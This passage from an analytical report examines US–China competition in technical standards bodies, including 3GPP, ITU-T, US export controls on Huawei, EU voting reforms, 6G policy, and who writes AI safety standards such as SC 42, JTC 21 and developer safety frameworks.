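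Coordination of this kind is more useful at 3GPP than at ISO because each additional Chinese company with voting rights adds a vote. The industry-led structure that protects 3GPP from governments also gives a government or a dominant company a reason to coordinate its industry.

### Subsidies and weak proposals

Nobody seriously disputes that the subsidies exist, because most of the evidence for them comes from official Chinese documents. In March 2022, Beijing's Chaoyang District offered up to 30,000 yuan to organisations that helped write an international standard. Other authorities pay up to one million yuan (about $155,000) a year to companies that lead such work, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

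At the same exchange rate, 30,000 yuan is about $4,650, which would pay for less than a week of a standards engineer's work at the estimated $300,000 a year. Even the million yuan would cover only about half a year. A university or small firm might write a proposal for the money, but Huawei, with its large delegation, would hardly notice it. Many of the schemes also cap payments, and the most active companies probably keep submitting documents after reaching the cap.

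In its defence act for 2021, Congress required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to commission a study of how such policies had affected standards bodies. The result was *A New “Great Game?”* (2022) by Exovera, which belongs to an American defence contractor. Exovera's analysts read Chinese policy documents and earlier research, and counted members, leadership posts and proposals at ISO and at ITU-T, the part of the ITU that writes telecoms standards.

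Chinese organisations sponsored or co-sponsored 29% of contributions to ITU-T study groups in 2012 and 53% in 2021, while the American share stayed at around 10%. China's contributions increased from 448 to 1,055 a year. Standards experts complained that many were of low quality, solved no real problem or were not technical. Government bodies had also encouraged participants to split their proposals, which inflates the count.

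ITU-T's procedures do little to discourage this. Members can submit as many contributions as they like. Of 2,766 work items in progress between 2017 and 2022, only two ended as "not approved", though members discontinued or postponed others. Members can therefore easily get many standards approved by submitting many proposals. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that some American companies have left ITU-T because of such behaviour and that many firms ignore its standards.

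Some of the Chinese work was more than padding, though. Exovera's analysts found that Chinese participants had written many of the documents on which later standards build, such as definitions and reference architectures, which lay out the main parts of a system and how they fit together. For example, Chinese editors led all of ITU-T's standards on performance indicators for smart cities. Their work may have a lasting influence on what cities measure and which products they buy.

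China also faced little competition in some of these areas. Since 2012, Chinese members had submitted 403 contributions with "Internet of Things" in the title, compared with two from American members. These counts measure participation, not whether China pushed anyone aside. At 3GPP, Huawei's approval rate has been close to those of Ericsson and Nokia, which would be unlikely if subsidies had produced a flood of worthless documents.

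### Pressure through loans and trade

Critics also accuse China of using loans and construction contracts to make other countries adopt its standards. The clearest cases are railways. Rühlig lists lines in Indonesia, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Laos that Chinese companies built to Chinese standards, often with Chinese loans. Since track, signalling and power supply have to work together, a country that accepts such a package may depend on Chinese suppliers for decades. Rühlig considers this spread of standards outside the formal bodies by far the most worrying development for Europe and the United States.

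Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases beyond a handful of railways. China had signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions by September 2019, but Chinese experts say many have "no substance". More cases may have gone unreported because loan contracts are often secret.

None of the railway deals involved changing a vote in a standards body, because China could apply its own standards to the lines it was building without one. Huawei's 4G networks, however, follow the same 3GPP specifications as Ericsson's, so any phone can connect to them. Exovera cites an estimate that Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks and presents this as a way of locking countries into Chinese standards, but those networks don't use a separate Chinese standard. Operators may still find it expensive to replace Huawei's equipment for other reasons.

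### Power gained within the rules

Rühlig would be concerned even if Chinese participants never cheated. He argues that China has adopted methods that Western companies have long used, such as investing in expertise, making proposals early and coordinating positions, but with much more state involvement. Privately owned Chinese companies employ less than 28% of the standards experts registered in China. When a Chinese company succeeds, its government may also gain from royalties, other countries' dependence on Chinese suppliers, or technical designs that reflect its preferences on matters such as privacy. Pollock and Taylor, in *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, similarly describe China's "astute use of process", which they say democracies were unprepared for.

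This argument is harder to answer than the accusation of manipulation, because evidence that Chinese delegates follow the rules doesn't rebut it. It also applies to a lot of ordinary behaviour. Rühlig himself doesn't find China's growing influence surprising or alarming in itself, because the country has become more innovative. *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics* (Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Dutch institute Clingendael, likewise treats technological capability as the main source of a country's position in standardisation. Influence by itself is also weak evidence of abuse. According to Exovera, the Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the Future* (2021) found that the United States held at least half of the votes in 11 of 39 standards bodies.

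The argument is strongest where the participant is part of the state. A Chinese testing centre overseen by the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, helped lead ISO and IEC work on security tests for quantum key distribution, a way of exchanging encryption keys. Industry experts told Exovera or wrote in public comments that such bodies were unlikely to deliberately insert weaknesses into a standard, presumably because specialists from many countries read the drafts. An intelligence agency could still learn a lot from the work.

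In September 2025, Senator Mark Warner extended the concern to groups such as the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used AI software, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, which writes standards for networks in AI data centres (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). He objected that they had admitted leading Chinese companies, in some cases to governance roles, but offered no evidence that the companies had manipulated decisions.

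### How common is manipulation?

Before Exovera's study, NIST asked for public comments on China's role in standards. For *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards*, Feldgoise and Sheehan (2021) read the 15 submissions from private American organisations, most of them industry associations. Three organisations claimed that Chinese participants were exerting unfair influence, and only one of the three described an incident. More than half, however, thought that China's political system encouraged companies to participate more than the market would.

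Fifteen submissions are a small sample, and silence about manipulation is weaker evidence than a denial. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that organisations may have kept quiet because they feared a backlash in China or an excessive reaction in Washington. Many members of these associations do business in China and could have lost some of it. The associations also wanted public money for standards work and looser export controls, and both are easier to argue for if the standards bodies are basically sound. But American standards professionals, who could speak more freely in private, also gave Sheehan and Feldgoise the impression that manipulation was the exception. They call their conclusion tentative and recommend a proper survey.

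Exovera reached similar conclusions. Its analysts reported that the vast majority of industry experts trusted the rules of ISO and IEC to prevent any one country from gaining outsized influence, with ITU-T as the notable exception. The two sets of conclusions are not fully independent, because Exovera's analysts drew on the same public comments. Still, Exovera is a defence contractor's subsidiary and might be expected to emphasise the threat, so its fairly moderate findings are more credible.

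The study could not determine whether anyone had voted under instructions. ISO and ITU-T don't publish records of votes and discussions, and they remove authors' names from finished standards, so the analysts mostly measured activity. They made no comparable count for 3GPP and relied instead on a comment from ATIS, 3GPP's American partner organisation, which named Chinese companies among the most active in attendance and voting in several groups, including RAN1. ATIS wrote that a dominant presence "can certainly influence outcomes", which is true of any large participant and is far from an accusation.

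The best evidence about 3GPP itself comes from people who work there. For *The 'China' question in mobile Internet standard-making* (2021), Nanni conducted semi-structured interviews with experts, including engineers who write mobile standards. He concluded that Chinese companies and public bodies had gained influence as China grew richer and more powerful, but were not necessarily trying to change 3GPP's norms and rules. This undermines the idea that China wants to replace the system. The interviews are less useful for detecting misconduct, because a participant can accept the rules in general and still break them in an important election, and interviewees may be reluctant to accuse colleagues they will have to negotiate with again.

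ITIF, which is suspicious of Chinese ambitions, also judged in 2021 that 5G standards bodies appeared to be working well. So people who doubt the claims of manipulation and at least some of those who worry about Chinese influence agree on how 3GPP functions. They disagree more about how much the exceptions matter and whether they will become more common.

### Who writes surveillance into 5G?

Researchers can examine the content of standards, where Warner and Rubio feared planted deficiencies, more directly than they can examine private pressure. An obvious place to look is lawful interception, the functions that let police and other agencies monitor communications. Most governments require operators to provide these functions, and 3GPP writes specifications for them.

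Becker, ten Oever and Nanni (2024), in *Interrogating the standardisation of surveillance in 5G amid US–China competition*, collected 3GPP documents from the web and used software to find the relevant ones. They found no sign of the rivalry between China and the West in 3GPP's work on interception standards. European and American governments took part in writing these standards, while the Chinese government did not.

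Beijing controls China's main operators and can impose its own interception requirements on them, so one possible explanation for China's absence is that it has no need for an international standard. The study is good evidence against a visible Chinese campaign to write state surveillance into this part of 5G. But interception is a small part of 3GPP's work, and meeting documents don't record what companies say to each other in private, so the study doesn't show whether Huawei put pressure on other companies in RAN1. Becker and colleagues argue that China's absence feeds distrust of 5G and that involving China more could build trust.

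Ten Oever later summarised this study and two related ones in *The Geopolitics Behind Your Phone's Signal*, written for PITG, a group of public-interest technologists. He writes that evidence that China has deliberately introduced vulnerabilities into 5G infrastructure "remains elusive", while known weaknesses in telecoms standards often go unrepaired for years. He adds that attackers have reportedly exploited the access that Western governments built into networks for their own use. He co-wrote all three studies, so the summary is not independent confirmation. But he describes a security problem that would exist even if no Chinese company had ever joined 3GPP.

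### New IP and the weakness of the ITU

Huawei's "New IP" proposal did the most to confirm Western fears. The Internet Protocol, or IP, is the set of rules for addressing data and passing it between networks. Huawei argued that future uses, such as holographic calls and emergency systems that need very fast responses, would require a better protocol. It developed the idea with China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry.

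According to Rühlig, the New IP proposal first failed at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the existing Internet Protocol. Huawei had more opportunity to promote it at ITU-T. A researcher from Huawei's American subsidiary Futurewei chaired ITU-T's group on the networks of 2030, set up in 2018, and put New IP on the agenda at the group's first full meeting. In 2019, ITU-T's advisory group received a series of proposals for a project that would involve the whole organisation.

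The IETF and other opponents of New IP argued that Huawei had misrepresented the current internet and ignored work already under way, and that new protocols could split the internet into networks that would no longer connect properly. Critics also feared that the design would give governments more control over what people do online. Huawei called New IP a research initiative, and in July 2020 supporters renamed it "Future Vertical Communications Networks". But in December 2020, the responsible ITU-T study group voted to reject all work items related to New IP and banned discussion of it until March 2022.

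New IP therefore failed even in the body where Chinese influence was greatest. Exovera's analysts take this as proof that the United States and its partners can stop a proposal at the ITU when they make the effort. The failure also suggests that ITU-T is more vulnerable in the routine work that other countries leave to China than in formal votes, where China is one state among many. Routine documents, such as those defining terms for smart cities, usually don't attract the powerful opponents that New IP's proposal to redesign the internet did.

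The idea failed in one body but, according to Rühlig, later resurfaced in a limited form at ETSI. Taking a rejected proposal to another body is legal, and Western companies also look for the most favourable place to standardise their technology. But it forces opponents to follow the proposal from one organisation to the next, which is easier for a company of Huawei's size than for most of its critics.

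If New IP had passed, equipment makers elsewhere could have ignored it, but even an ignored ITU-T standard can be useful to China at home. World Trade Organization rules require countries to base their product requirements on international standards, so that they can't use domestic ones to keep out foreign goods. Sheehan and Feldgoise explain that China can get around this by having ITU-T approve a domestic standard, then requiring it of every company selling in China and describing it as international. Foreign firms would have to redesign their products for the Chinese market, while their Chinese competitors would already comply.

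## What did Western counter-measures do to standards work?

US restrictions on Huawei discouraged American companies from sharing information in standards bodies. The Commerce Department took five years to write exemptions that removed most of the problem. The evidence that companies held back comes largely from their own complaints, and little of it concerns 3GPP. 3GPP did not split, and its Chinese, American and European members are now writing 6G standards together. Europe changed who votes on some European standards but did not change 3GPP's procedures.

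### How a conversation can be an export

The Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. The official notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls. Its stated reason was an indictment that accused Huawei of violating US sanctions on Iran, not fear of Chinese influence over standards. From then on, anyone supplying Huawei with items covered by US export rules needed a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse.

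These rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company "releases" technology by sharing it with a foreign person in speech or writing, in the United States or abroad, or by letting that person inspect a product that reveals it. The 2019 edition of the rules gives an oral briefing to a foreign national as an example of an export (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019).

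Before the listing, American companies could share a lot of ordinary commercial technology with Chinese ones without a licence. Suppose a Qualcomm engineer used unpublished test results to explain to a Huawei delegate why a decoder failed at certain code rates. In April 2019 this would probably have been routine standards work, but after the listing it could be an illegal export unless the government made an exception.

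The rules exempt published information. 3GPP puts contributions on a public website, so submitted papers were fairly safe to discuss. It was riskier to share drafts with possible co-signatories, answer questions or discuss a compromise in private, and consensus depends on all three. According to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”*, companies were unsure whether merely having a listed company present while they discussed unpublished information could break the rules. Violations can lead to heavy fines and even prison, so cautious company lawyers had good reason to tell engineers to say less.

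### Five years of exemptions

The department made a first exception within days, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed companies to work with Huawei "as necessary for the development of 5G standards" in recognised bodies, and named 3GPP among them. In August 2019 the Bureau extended the licence but dropped this clause, because it had concluded that existing rules already allowed this work. It issued an advisory opinion explaining how the exemption for published information applied, but later withdrew it. For ten months, companies therefore had to rely on an interpretation of the general rules instead of explicit permission.

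Three further rules gradually widened the exemption:

| In force from | Recipients covered | What companies could share without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | Huawei and 68 affiliates | Whatever was necessary to develop 5G standards |
| 19 August 2019 | No special exception for standards | Information already outside the licence requirement, such as published documents |
| 18 June 2020 | Huawei and 114 affiliates | Low-level technology, to develop or revise a standard in a standards organisation |
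| 9 September 2022 | All companies on the Entity List, unless other controls applied to them | The same, plus low-level software and some encryption technology, if the standard was to be published |
| 18 July 2024 | Any recipient | The same items, now outside these export rules altogether, including for work on standards already published |

"Low-level" means that the technology is not on the government's main control list, or is on it only for anti-terrorism reasons. More sensitive technology can still require a licence, even if a company wants to propose it for a standard.

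The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) settled much of the question for Huawei, but for no other listed company. The Bureau received 22 comments on it, 18 from associations and industry organisations. All the commenters generally supported it, but most said that companies were still uncertain because other listed companies also took part in standards work. Some standards bodies don't require participants to disclose their employers. This was less of a problem at 3GPP, where delegates represent registered members.

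The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the exemption to the whole list, but one-on-one conversations unrelated to standards work still required a licence. That distinction is hard to maintain in corridor conversations, where a discussion of a decoder can easily turn to a company's next chip. *Department of Commerce Gives Industry What it asked for*, a commentary on the 2022 rule, noted that the Bureau had not said what counted as "low-level" technology, or whether a standard available only to an organisation's members counted as published. The second question hardly affected 3GPP, since anyone can download its specifications.

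Companies also wanted to know whether they could test products against a finished standard. One commenter described "plugfests", where competitors connect unreleased products and exchange confidential details to find out why they don't work together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) confirmed that work on published standards qualified. It also extended the exemption to provisions that the 2022 version had not covered, under which the government had listed over 400 entities since the 2020 rule. A week later, the bureau's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations; Corrections* (2024) corrected Entity List wording that the new rule had changed by mistake.

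The exemption has outlasted the administration that introduced it. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* still excluded information and software released for standards-related activity.

### How far American companies held back

In its 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that American companies "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies". It added that these bodies had begun to see the United States as a less suitable place to meet. One organisation expected its legal department to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another commenter warned that companies excluded from standards work might not share the security flaws they found.

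The restrictions put American companies at a disadvantage because Huawei still took part in meetings. Huawei could present its proposals and answer questions about them, while an American competitor might have to clear its answers with a lawyer. The Bureau concluded that losing American influence was a much greater threat to national security than releasing low-level technology. That conclusion is fairly credible, because an agency has little reason to exaggerate the damage done by its own rules. But the Bureau relied heavily on organisations that wanted looser controls, received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule, and gave no figures for missed meetings or withheld proposals.

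Measuring the Entity List's effect at 3GPP would require comparing American and European companies before and after May 2019. A researcher could count how many delegates they sent, how many proposals they submitted and how often they co-signed with Huawei. European companies are an imperfect comparison group because US export rules can also apply to them when they share American-origin technology. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* includes attendance data for 3GPP and other bodies, but uses it to compare Chinese and Western participation, not to isolate the list's effect.

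Indirect evidence suggests that American companies did not leave 3GPP, since they still held nearly a third of its chairs in 2025. But their share of chairs can't show whether American engineers spoke less freely after the listing or avoided private talks with Huawei. Any such effect would probably have been largest between August 2019 and June 2020, when no explicit exception covered standards work.

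### The IEEE and Huawei's reviewers

In late May 2019, the IEEE, the engineers' society behind the Wi-Fi specifications, restricted Huawei employees from "certain aspects of the publication peer review and editorial process" as a precaution against breaking export rules (Harris, 2019, *IEEE lifts ban on Huawei researchers*). Reviewers see unpublished research, so the IEEE had some reason to worry that sending a manuscript to a Huawei employee might count as an export.

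The decision angered many researchers. The China Computer Federation announced the next day that it would suspend cooperation with the IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. The IEEE lifted the restrictions on 2 June, four days after imposing them. According to the South China Morning Post, the US government had clarified that the export controls did not apply to the IEEE's publication activities. In *A message from the IEEE President*, Moura (2019) explained that the IEEE had acted quickly to protect its volunteers and members.

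The restrictions applied to journals and did not stop Huawei from writing Wi-Fi standards. The temporary licence had named the IEEE as a body where companies could work with Huawei on 5G. Still, the IEEE, a large organisation with legal advice, had misjudged what the controls required, and many smaller organisations faced similar questions about their meetings. The IEEE reversed its decision within days, but it was harder to undo the suspicion that an American institution might exclude Chinese engineers at short notice.

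### Equipment bans are a separate matter

Several Western governments also restricted Huawei's equipment. In July 2020, for example, Britain told its operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Such a ban does not stop Huawei from attending 3GPP meetings, submitting proposals or voting.

Banning Huawei's equipment does not remove its technology from the network. A British operator that replaces a Huawei base station with one from Ericsson still uses the same 3GPP specifications, including polar codes, and may still pay for Huawei's patents through the price of the new equipment. The bans respond to the fear that a supplier could spy on a network or disable it, and changing the standard would do little to prevent that. The Entity List instead limits what others may supply to Huawei.

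### Europe's change to voting rules

In its standardisation strategy of February 2022, the European Commission objected that some multinational companies held more votes in European standards bodies, particularly ETSI, than the organisations representing all interested parties. ETSI lets companies join directly and weights many votes by company size, and its members include the European subsidiaries of American and Asian companies.

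Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which has applied since July 2023, restricts who can make decisions on standards that the Commission requests to support EU law and policy. Only representatives of national standards bodies may now decide whether to accept a request, which new projects to start for it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard. Companies can still take part in the technical work and help write the drafts.

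The regulation limits the formal power of Huawei's European subsidiaries, but also that of Qualcomm's and Apple's subsidiaries and of European companies such as Ericsson. It does not change voting within 3GPP. Most 3GPP specifications come from the industry's own plans, not from a Commission request, so the regulation would not have altered RAN1's choice of codes. The regulation matters much more for standards that companies use to prove they comply with EU law.

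### The American strategy of 2023

The US government's National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology, announced on 4 May 2023, relied mainly on encouraging Americans to take part in setting standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security summarises its four objectives as investment, participation, a skilled workforce, and the integrity and inclusivity of standards work. The strategy was meant to support a system led by private companies, and its priorities included communications networks.

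The export rule of July 2024 was one practical result of the strategy. The government had promised in the strategy to remove barriers to private participation, and the Bureau identified its own controls as one. NIST published a plan for implementing the strategy the same month. The strategy's other aims depend on continued funding and on companies' willingness to send engineers to meetings, so they are easier to abandon than a change in export law.

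### Arguments for and against intervention

ITIF thought American policymakers were right to be wary even though 3GPP was working well in 2021, because rules that had worked so far might not withstand a determined attempt to subvert them, especially in smaller or weaker bodies. It recommended that governments observe meetings informally and support good governance, and that Congress let companies count standards work towards the research tax credit. It also wanted more spending on research and technical education, because good proposals begin in the laboratory years before they reach a standards body.

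ITIF opposed explicit government coordination of standards priorities. It argued that if Washington chose a preferred technology and asked American companies to support it, the companies might lock in an inferior design. China could also use this to justify its own coordination, or turn to purely Chinese standards bodies. ITIF cited Japan's experience with national standards, which encouraged innovation at home but badly damaged an industry that could not sell the resulting products abroad.

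Sheehan and Feldgoise thought the American response could be more dangerous than China's behaviour. They reported that American and European standards experts agreed that excluding China from international bodies would probably be a "death knell" for the system. A standard written without China would not cover one of the world's largest markets or many of its manufacturers. They recommended a survey on manipulation, that the United States and its allies share information about abuses, and that the US government help American participants compete.

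*Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* similarly argued that excluding some companies from technical exchanges departs from the openness on which standards bodies base their authority, and could eventually divide both the technology and the institutions. It also argued that some of the measures under discussion in Washington could look like government interference in competition between private companies, which Western critics accuse China of.

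The three sides disagree less than it first appears, since all accept that Chinese influence has grown, and neither ITIF nor Sheehan and Feldgoise wanted to exclude China. The exemptions suggest that the United States can deny Huawei advanced technology while writing standards with it, as long as the technology in a standard is much less sensitive than the technology needed to manufacture the product. For instance, anyone can read how a 5G polar code works, but that doesn't tell them how to make an advanced chip to decode it. This separation would be harder to maintain if writing a standard required revealing the sensitive technology itself.

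### Did 3GPP stay whole?

3GPP remained a single organisation throughout these disputes. Its Chinese and American partners committed to developing 6G there four years after the United States put Huawei on its Entity List. Companies from both countries have since led parts of that work, including the talks on channel coding.

3GPP survived partly because of the exemptions. The US government named 3GPP in its first exception and never barred Huawei from meetings, so 3GPP's survival doesn't prove that it could withstand a strict ban. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to stay. Ericsson and Nokia sell worldwide, and Chinese phone makers need their phones to work abroad.

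Standards have separated more in short-range radio. In 2020, Huawei and other Chinese companies founded the SparkLink Alliance, whose NearLink technology competes with Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. American restrictions gave them a reason to want a standard they controlled, though a successful alternative would also be commercially valuable. NearLink is much easier to introduce than a separate Chinese 6G would be, because a phone can connect to new headphones over NearLink and to older ones over Bluetooth. A separate 6G would need its own base stations and phones, and travellers would lose 6G service abroad unless their phones supported both versions.

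Governments increasingly describe 6G as a contest. In February 2024, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, endorsed principles for 6G that stressed security and trusted suppliers and called for global standards developed through open processes. A US presidential memorandum of December 2025, *Winning the 6G Race*, treated 6G as a matter of national security and sought foreign support for American positions. The EU funds 6G research through a joint programme with industry, and China's IMT-2030 promotion group coordinates Chinese research as its predecessor did for 5G. None of these policies requires a separate standard, but they give governments more reason to coordinate their companies before a 3GPP meeting.

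Spectrum is a more immediate source of division, as the analyst's warning in October 2026 suggested. The United States opened the whole 6 GHz band to Wi-Fi in 2020, while China assigned the upper part of it to mobile networks in 2023. In its memorandum, the United States instead looked to frequencies just above that band for 6G. Different frequencies need different filters and sometimes different antennas, which makes phones more expensive and can delay models sold worldwide. But 3GPP already writes specifications that work across dozens of bands, so the same 6G standard could serve both countries. Incompatible security requirements or network architectures would be harder to accommodate, because equipment built for different countries might not work together even on the same frequencies.

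## Who writes AI safety standards, and has rivalry reached them?

Rivalry between the United States and China has reached official strategies on AI standards, but there is little public evidence that it controls the committees that write the standards. National committees, government agencies and AI developers all write documents on AI safety. Most are voluntary and describe how any organisation should manage AI, and only a few deal specifically with the most capable models. There is also much less public data on who leads this work than there is for 3GPP.

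### The bodies and their documents

| Body | Who takes part | Main documents on safety | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI | National committees, which send experts and have one vote each | ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and 23894 on risk management (both 2023) | No, unless a law or contract requires it |
| JTC 21, the European committee on AI | Experts sent by European national standards bodies | Standards for the EU AI Act, including risk and quality management | Not directly, but compliance can bring a legal advantage |
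| NIST, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US officials, who take comments from companies and researchers | AI Risk Management Framework (2023), draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models (2024, revised 2025) | No |
| ITU-T | States and companies | Criteria for evaluating foundation models, the large models on which many applications run | No |
| TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | Chinese agencies, companies and research institutes | AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025), standard for labelling AI-generated content (2025) | The framework doesn't, but the labelling standard does |
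| Leading developers | Each company's own staff | Safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Partly, through laws such as California's |

ISO and IEC set up SC 42, their joint subcommittee on AI, in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. A draft international standard fails if more than a quarter of the votes cast oppose it. If 40 national committees voted, 11 could block a draft. Neither China nor the United States could block a draft alone or pass one without broad support.

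JTC 21's standards will have more legal weight. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies behind the committee, to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the Commission cites one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. A company can use another method, but then has to show that it is good enough.

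The Commission did not send this request to ETSI, Europe's third official standards body. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but the work took longer. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

China has several committees with overlapping roles. Besides TC260, one national committee follows the work of SC 42, and the industry ministry set up its own AI standards committee in 2024. Chinese standards can be mandatory or voluntary, so a document's legal force depends on its type and on whether a regulation refers to it. The labelling standard, for example, has been mandatory since September 2025.

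### Few standards for the most capable models

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. It requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct problems, and an outside auditor can certify compliance. A bank with a customer service chatbot can get the same certificate as a company training one of the world's most capable models. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. The standard does not specify which dangerous abilities a developer should test for, or when it should stop development.

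Developers try to answer those questions in their own frameworks. These name abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company intends to have in place if a model gains them. But each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish and follow such a framework, though they still decide much of its content.

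The EU's common document for these models is its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapter on safety and security covers models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers can use the code to show compliance until European standards exist. The code is voluntary, though it explains duties that are legally binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

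The formal standards bodies have produced far less for such models. Economic Daily's *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper, mentions the ITU's criteria for evaluating foundation models, to which Chinese organisations contributed. It also says China has proposed an international standard on the safety of large-model inference services, which run trained models to answer users' requests. The proposal is meant to give providers a common framework for safety measures. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the proposed standard's title alone doesn't show whether it would cover dangerous model abilities or mainly protect the service from attack.

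The most detailed rules for the most capable models come mainly from the companies that build them and from the EU's code. SC 42 has few standards on this part of AI safety, so a country could control little of it through SC 42.

### Counting China's share

In November 2026, Chinese officials announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational standards and 49 for particular sectors. Fu (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, reports that an official described this as a shift from active participation to leadership.

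The total is a poor measure of influence over AI safety. The sectoral standards cover areas such as smart cities, factories, logistics and water supply. The foundational ones cover data governance and human-computer interaction as well as security and trustworthiness, and the officials gave no separate figure for safety. They counted standards whose development China has led, which can include unfinished ones. They did not say how many AI standards other countries had led, so the total can't be used to calculate China's share or compare it with America's.

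AI is also a small part of China's standards work. Li (2026), in *2026年1月至9月我国牵头制定国际标准220项*, reports that China led 220 standards of all kinds at ISO and IEC in the first nine months of 2026 and made 318 new proposals, and that China's running total had reached 2,368. The 78 AI standards would make up about 3% of that total if the officials counted them in the same way.

The figures on experts have similar gaps. According to Economic Daily, almost 400 Chinese experts are registered for AI work at ISO and IEC, and several are project editors, who manage the text of a standard. As at 3GPP, sending more experts lets China do more of the work but brings no extra votes. Editors must also deal with objections from other countries before a text can pass.

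SC 42's first chair, Wael William Diab, was a senior director at Huawei in the United States when the committee began work. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. But Diab had come to the post through the American side, which runs the secretariat. His post would count as Chinese by employer but American by national committee, so his appointment is weak evidence that China controlled the committee.

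Standards for automated driving offer a better test of how a Chinese chair uses the post. *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021) examined an ISO working group on test scenarios for self-driving vehicles. A representative of China's state-backed automotive research centre led the group, and the centre also led the group's first proposal, on terms and definitions. But the group was also considering proposals reportedly led by experts from Japan and Britain, and another Chinese proposal failed to win support. Teleanu concluded that China did not appear to have used the post to advance its own proposal unfairly. This is only one group, and Teleanu tried and failed to interview Chinese participants in standards work, but the failed proposal suggests that the chair could not simply impose China's preferences.

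### Facial recognition at the ITU

The best-known political dispute over an AI standard took place at the ITU. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other forms of surveillance. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, so a standard that European governments could ignore might still influence what cities elsewhere bought.

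Teleanu describes the most controversial proposal, which China Telecom submitted in 2019 to the ITU-T study group on multimedia. It set out requirements for using facial recognition in video surveillance. A system would extract facial features from pictures and video, store them in a searchable database, and be able to compare one face with a library of images or one library with another.

The suggested uses included finding criminal suspects, checking hotel guests and recognising customers in shops. In one example, a shopping mall could trace the movements of people who often appeared in a certain place at certain times.

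Critics, particularly from European countries, objected that the facial recognition systems could detect race, skin colour, age and gender, which could lead to discrimination. They also complained that the draft did not clearly prevent operators from passing biometric data to others without consent. Some thought a technical standard was the wrong place to decide such questions, because legislators should first settle when facial recognition is lawful.

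Some critics also suspected that China Telecom had chosen the multimedia group to attract less attention. Participants interviewed by Teleanu pointed out that the group had worked on video surveillance for years, so new techniques such as facial recognition would naturally come up there. Both could be true, and the public account does not show what China Telecom intended.

The opponents' most effective move was to challenge the draft's initial placement on the ITU's faster approval route, which is meant for texts without policy or regulatory implications. Several member states argued that the draft had both kinds, and in June 2020 the ITU confirmed that it would follow the traditional route, which includes a formal consultation of member states. After several more rounds of discussion, the group dropped the proposal in April 2021.

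But much of the related work went ahead. Teleanu found 33 ITU-T work items from 2017 to 2020 that had "surveillance" in their titles, all with editors from Chinese organisations. By November 2021 the ITU had approved 15, 16 were still under study and only two had been discontinued, including China Telecom's. One standard approved in 2019 describes a system that takes a picture of a person and searches large amounts of video for similar faces, clothing or bodies. Another allows for optional face identification.

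The opponents therefore stopped the most conspicuous text but did not keep facial recognition out of ITU standards. As with New IP, routine work attracted less attention than the prominent proposal that governments stopped. The episode does not show that Chinese companies broke any rules, and the 33 items include ordinary protocols that have little to do with identifying people. Chinese proposals are also not the only source of standards that can be used for surveillance. Teleanu notes that a joint ISO/IEC committee had already adopted over 100 biometric standards, some of which companies are likely to use in surveillance products.

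### AI standards in national strategies

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance in international bodies. It therefore wanted the United States to use its position in those bodies to counter Chinese influence and to promote innovation and American values.

A month earlier, the Commerce Department had renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It gave the centre several tasks, including testing AI systems for national security risks and working with another part of NIST to ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. The language is openly competitive and goes further than the 2023 standards strategy, which emphasised participation. In February 2026 the centre started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks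 with little supervision. One of the initiative's aims is American leadership in international standards bodies.

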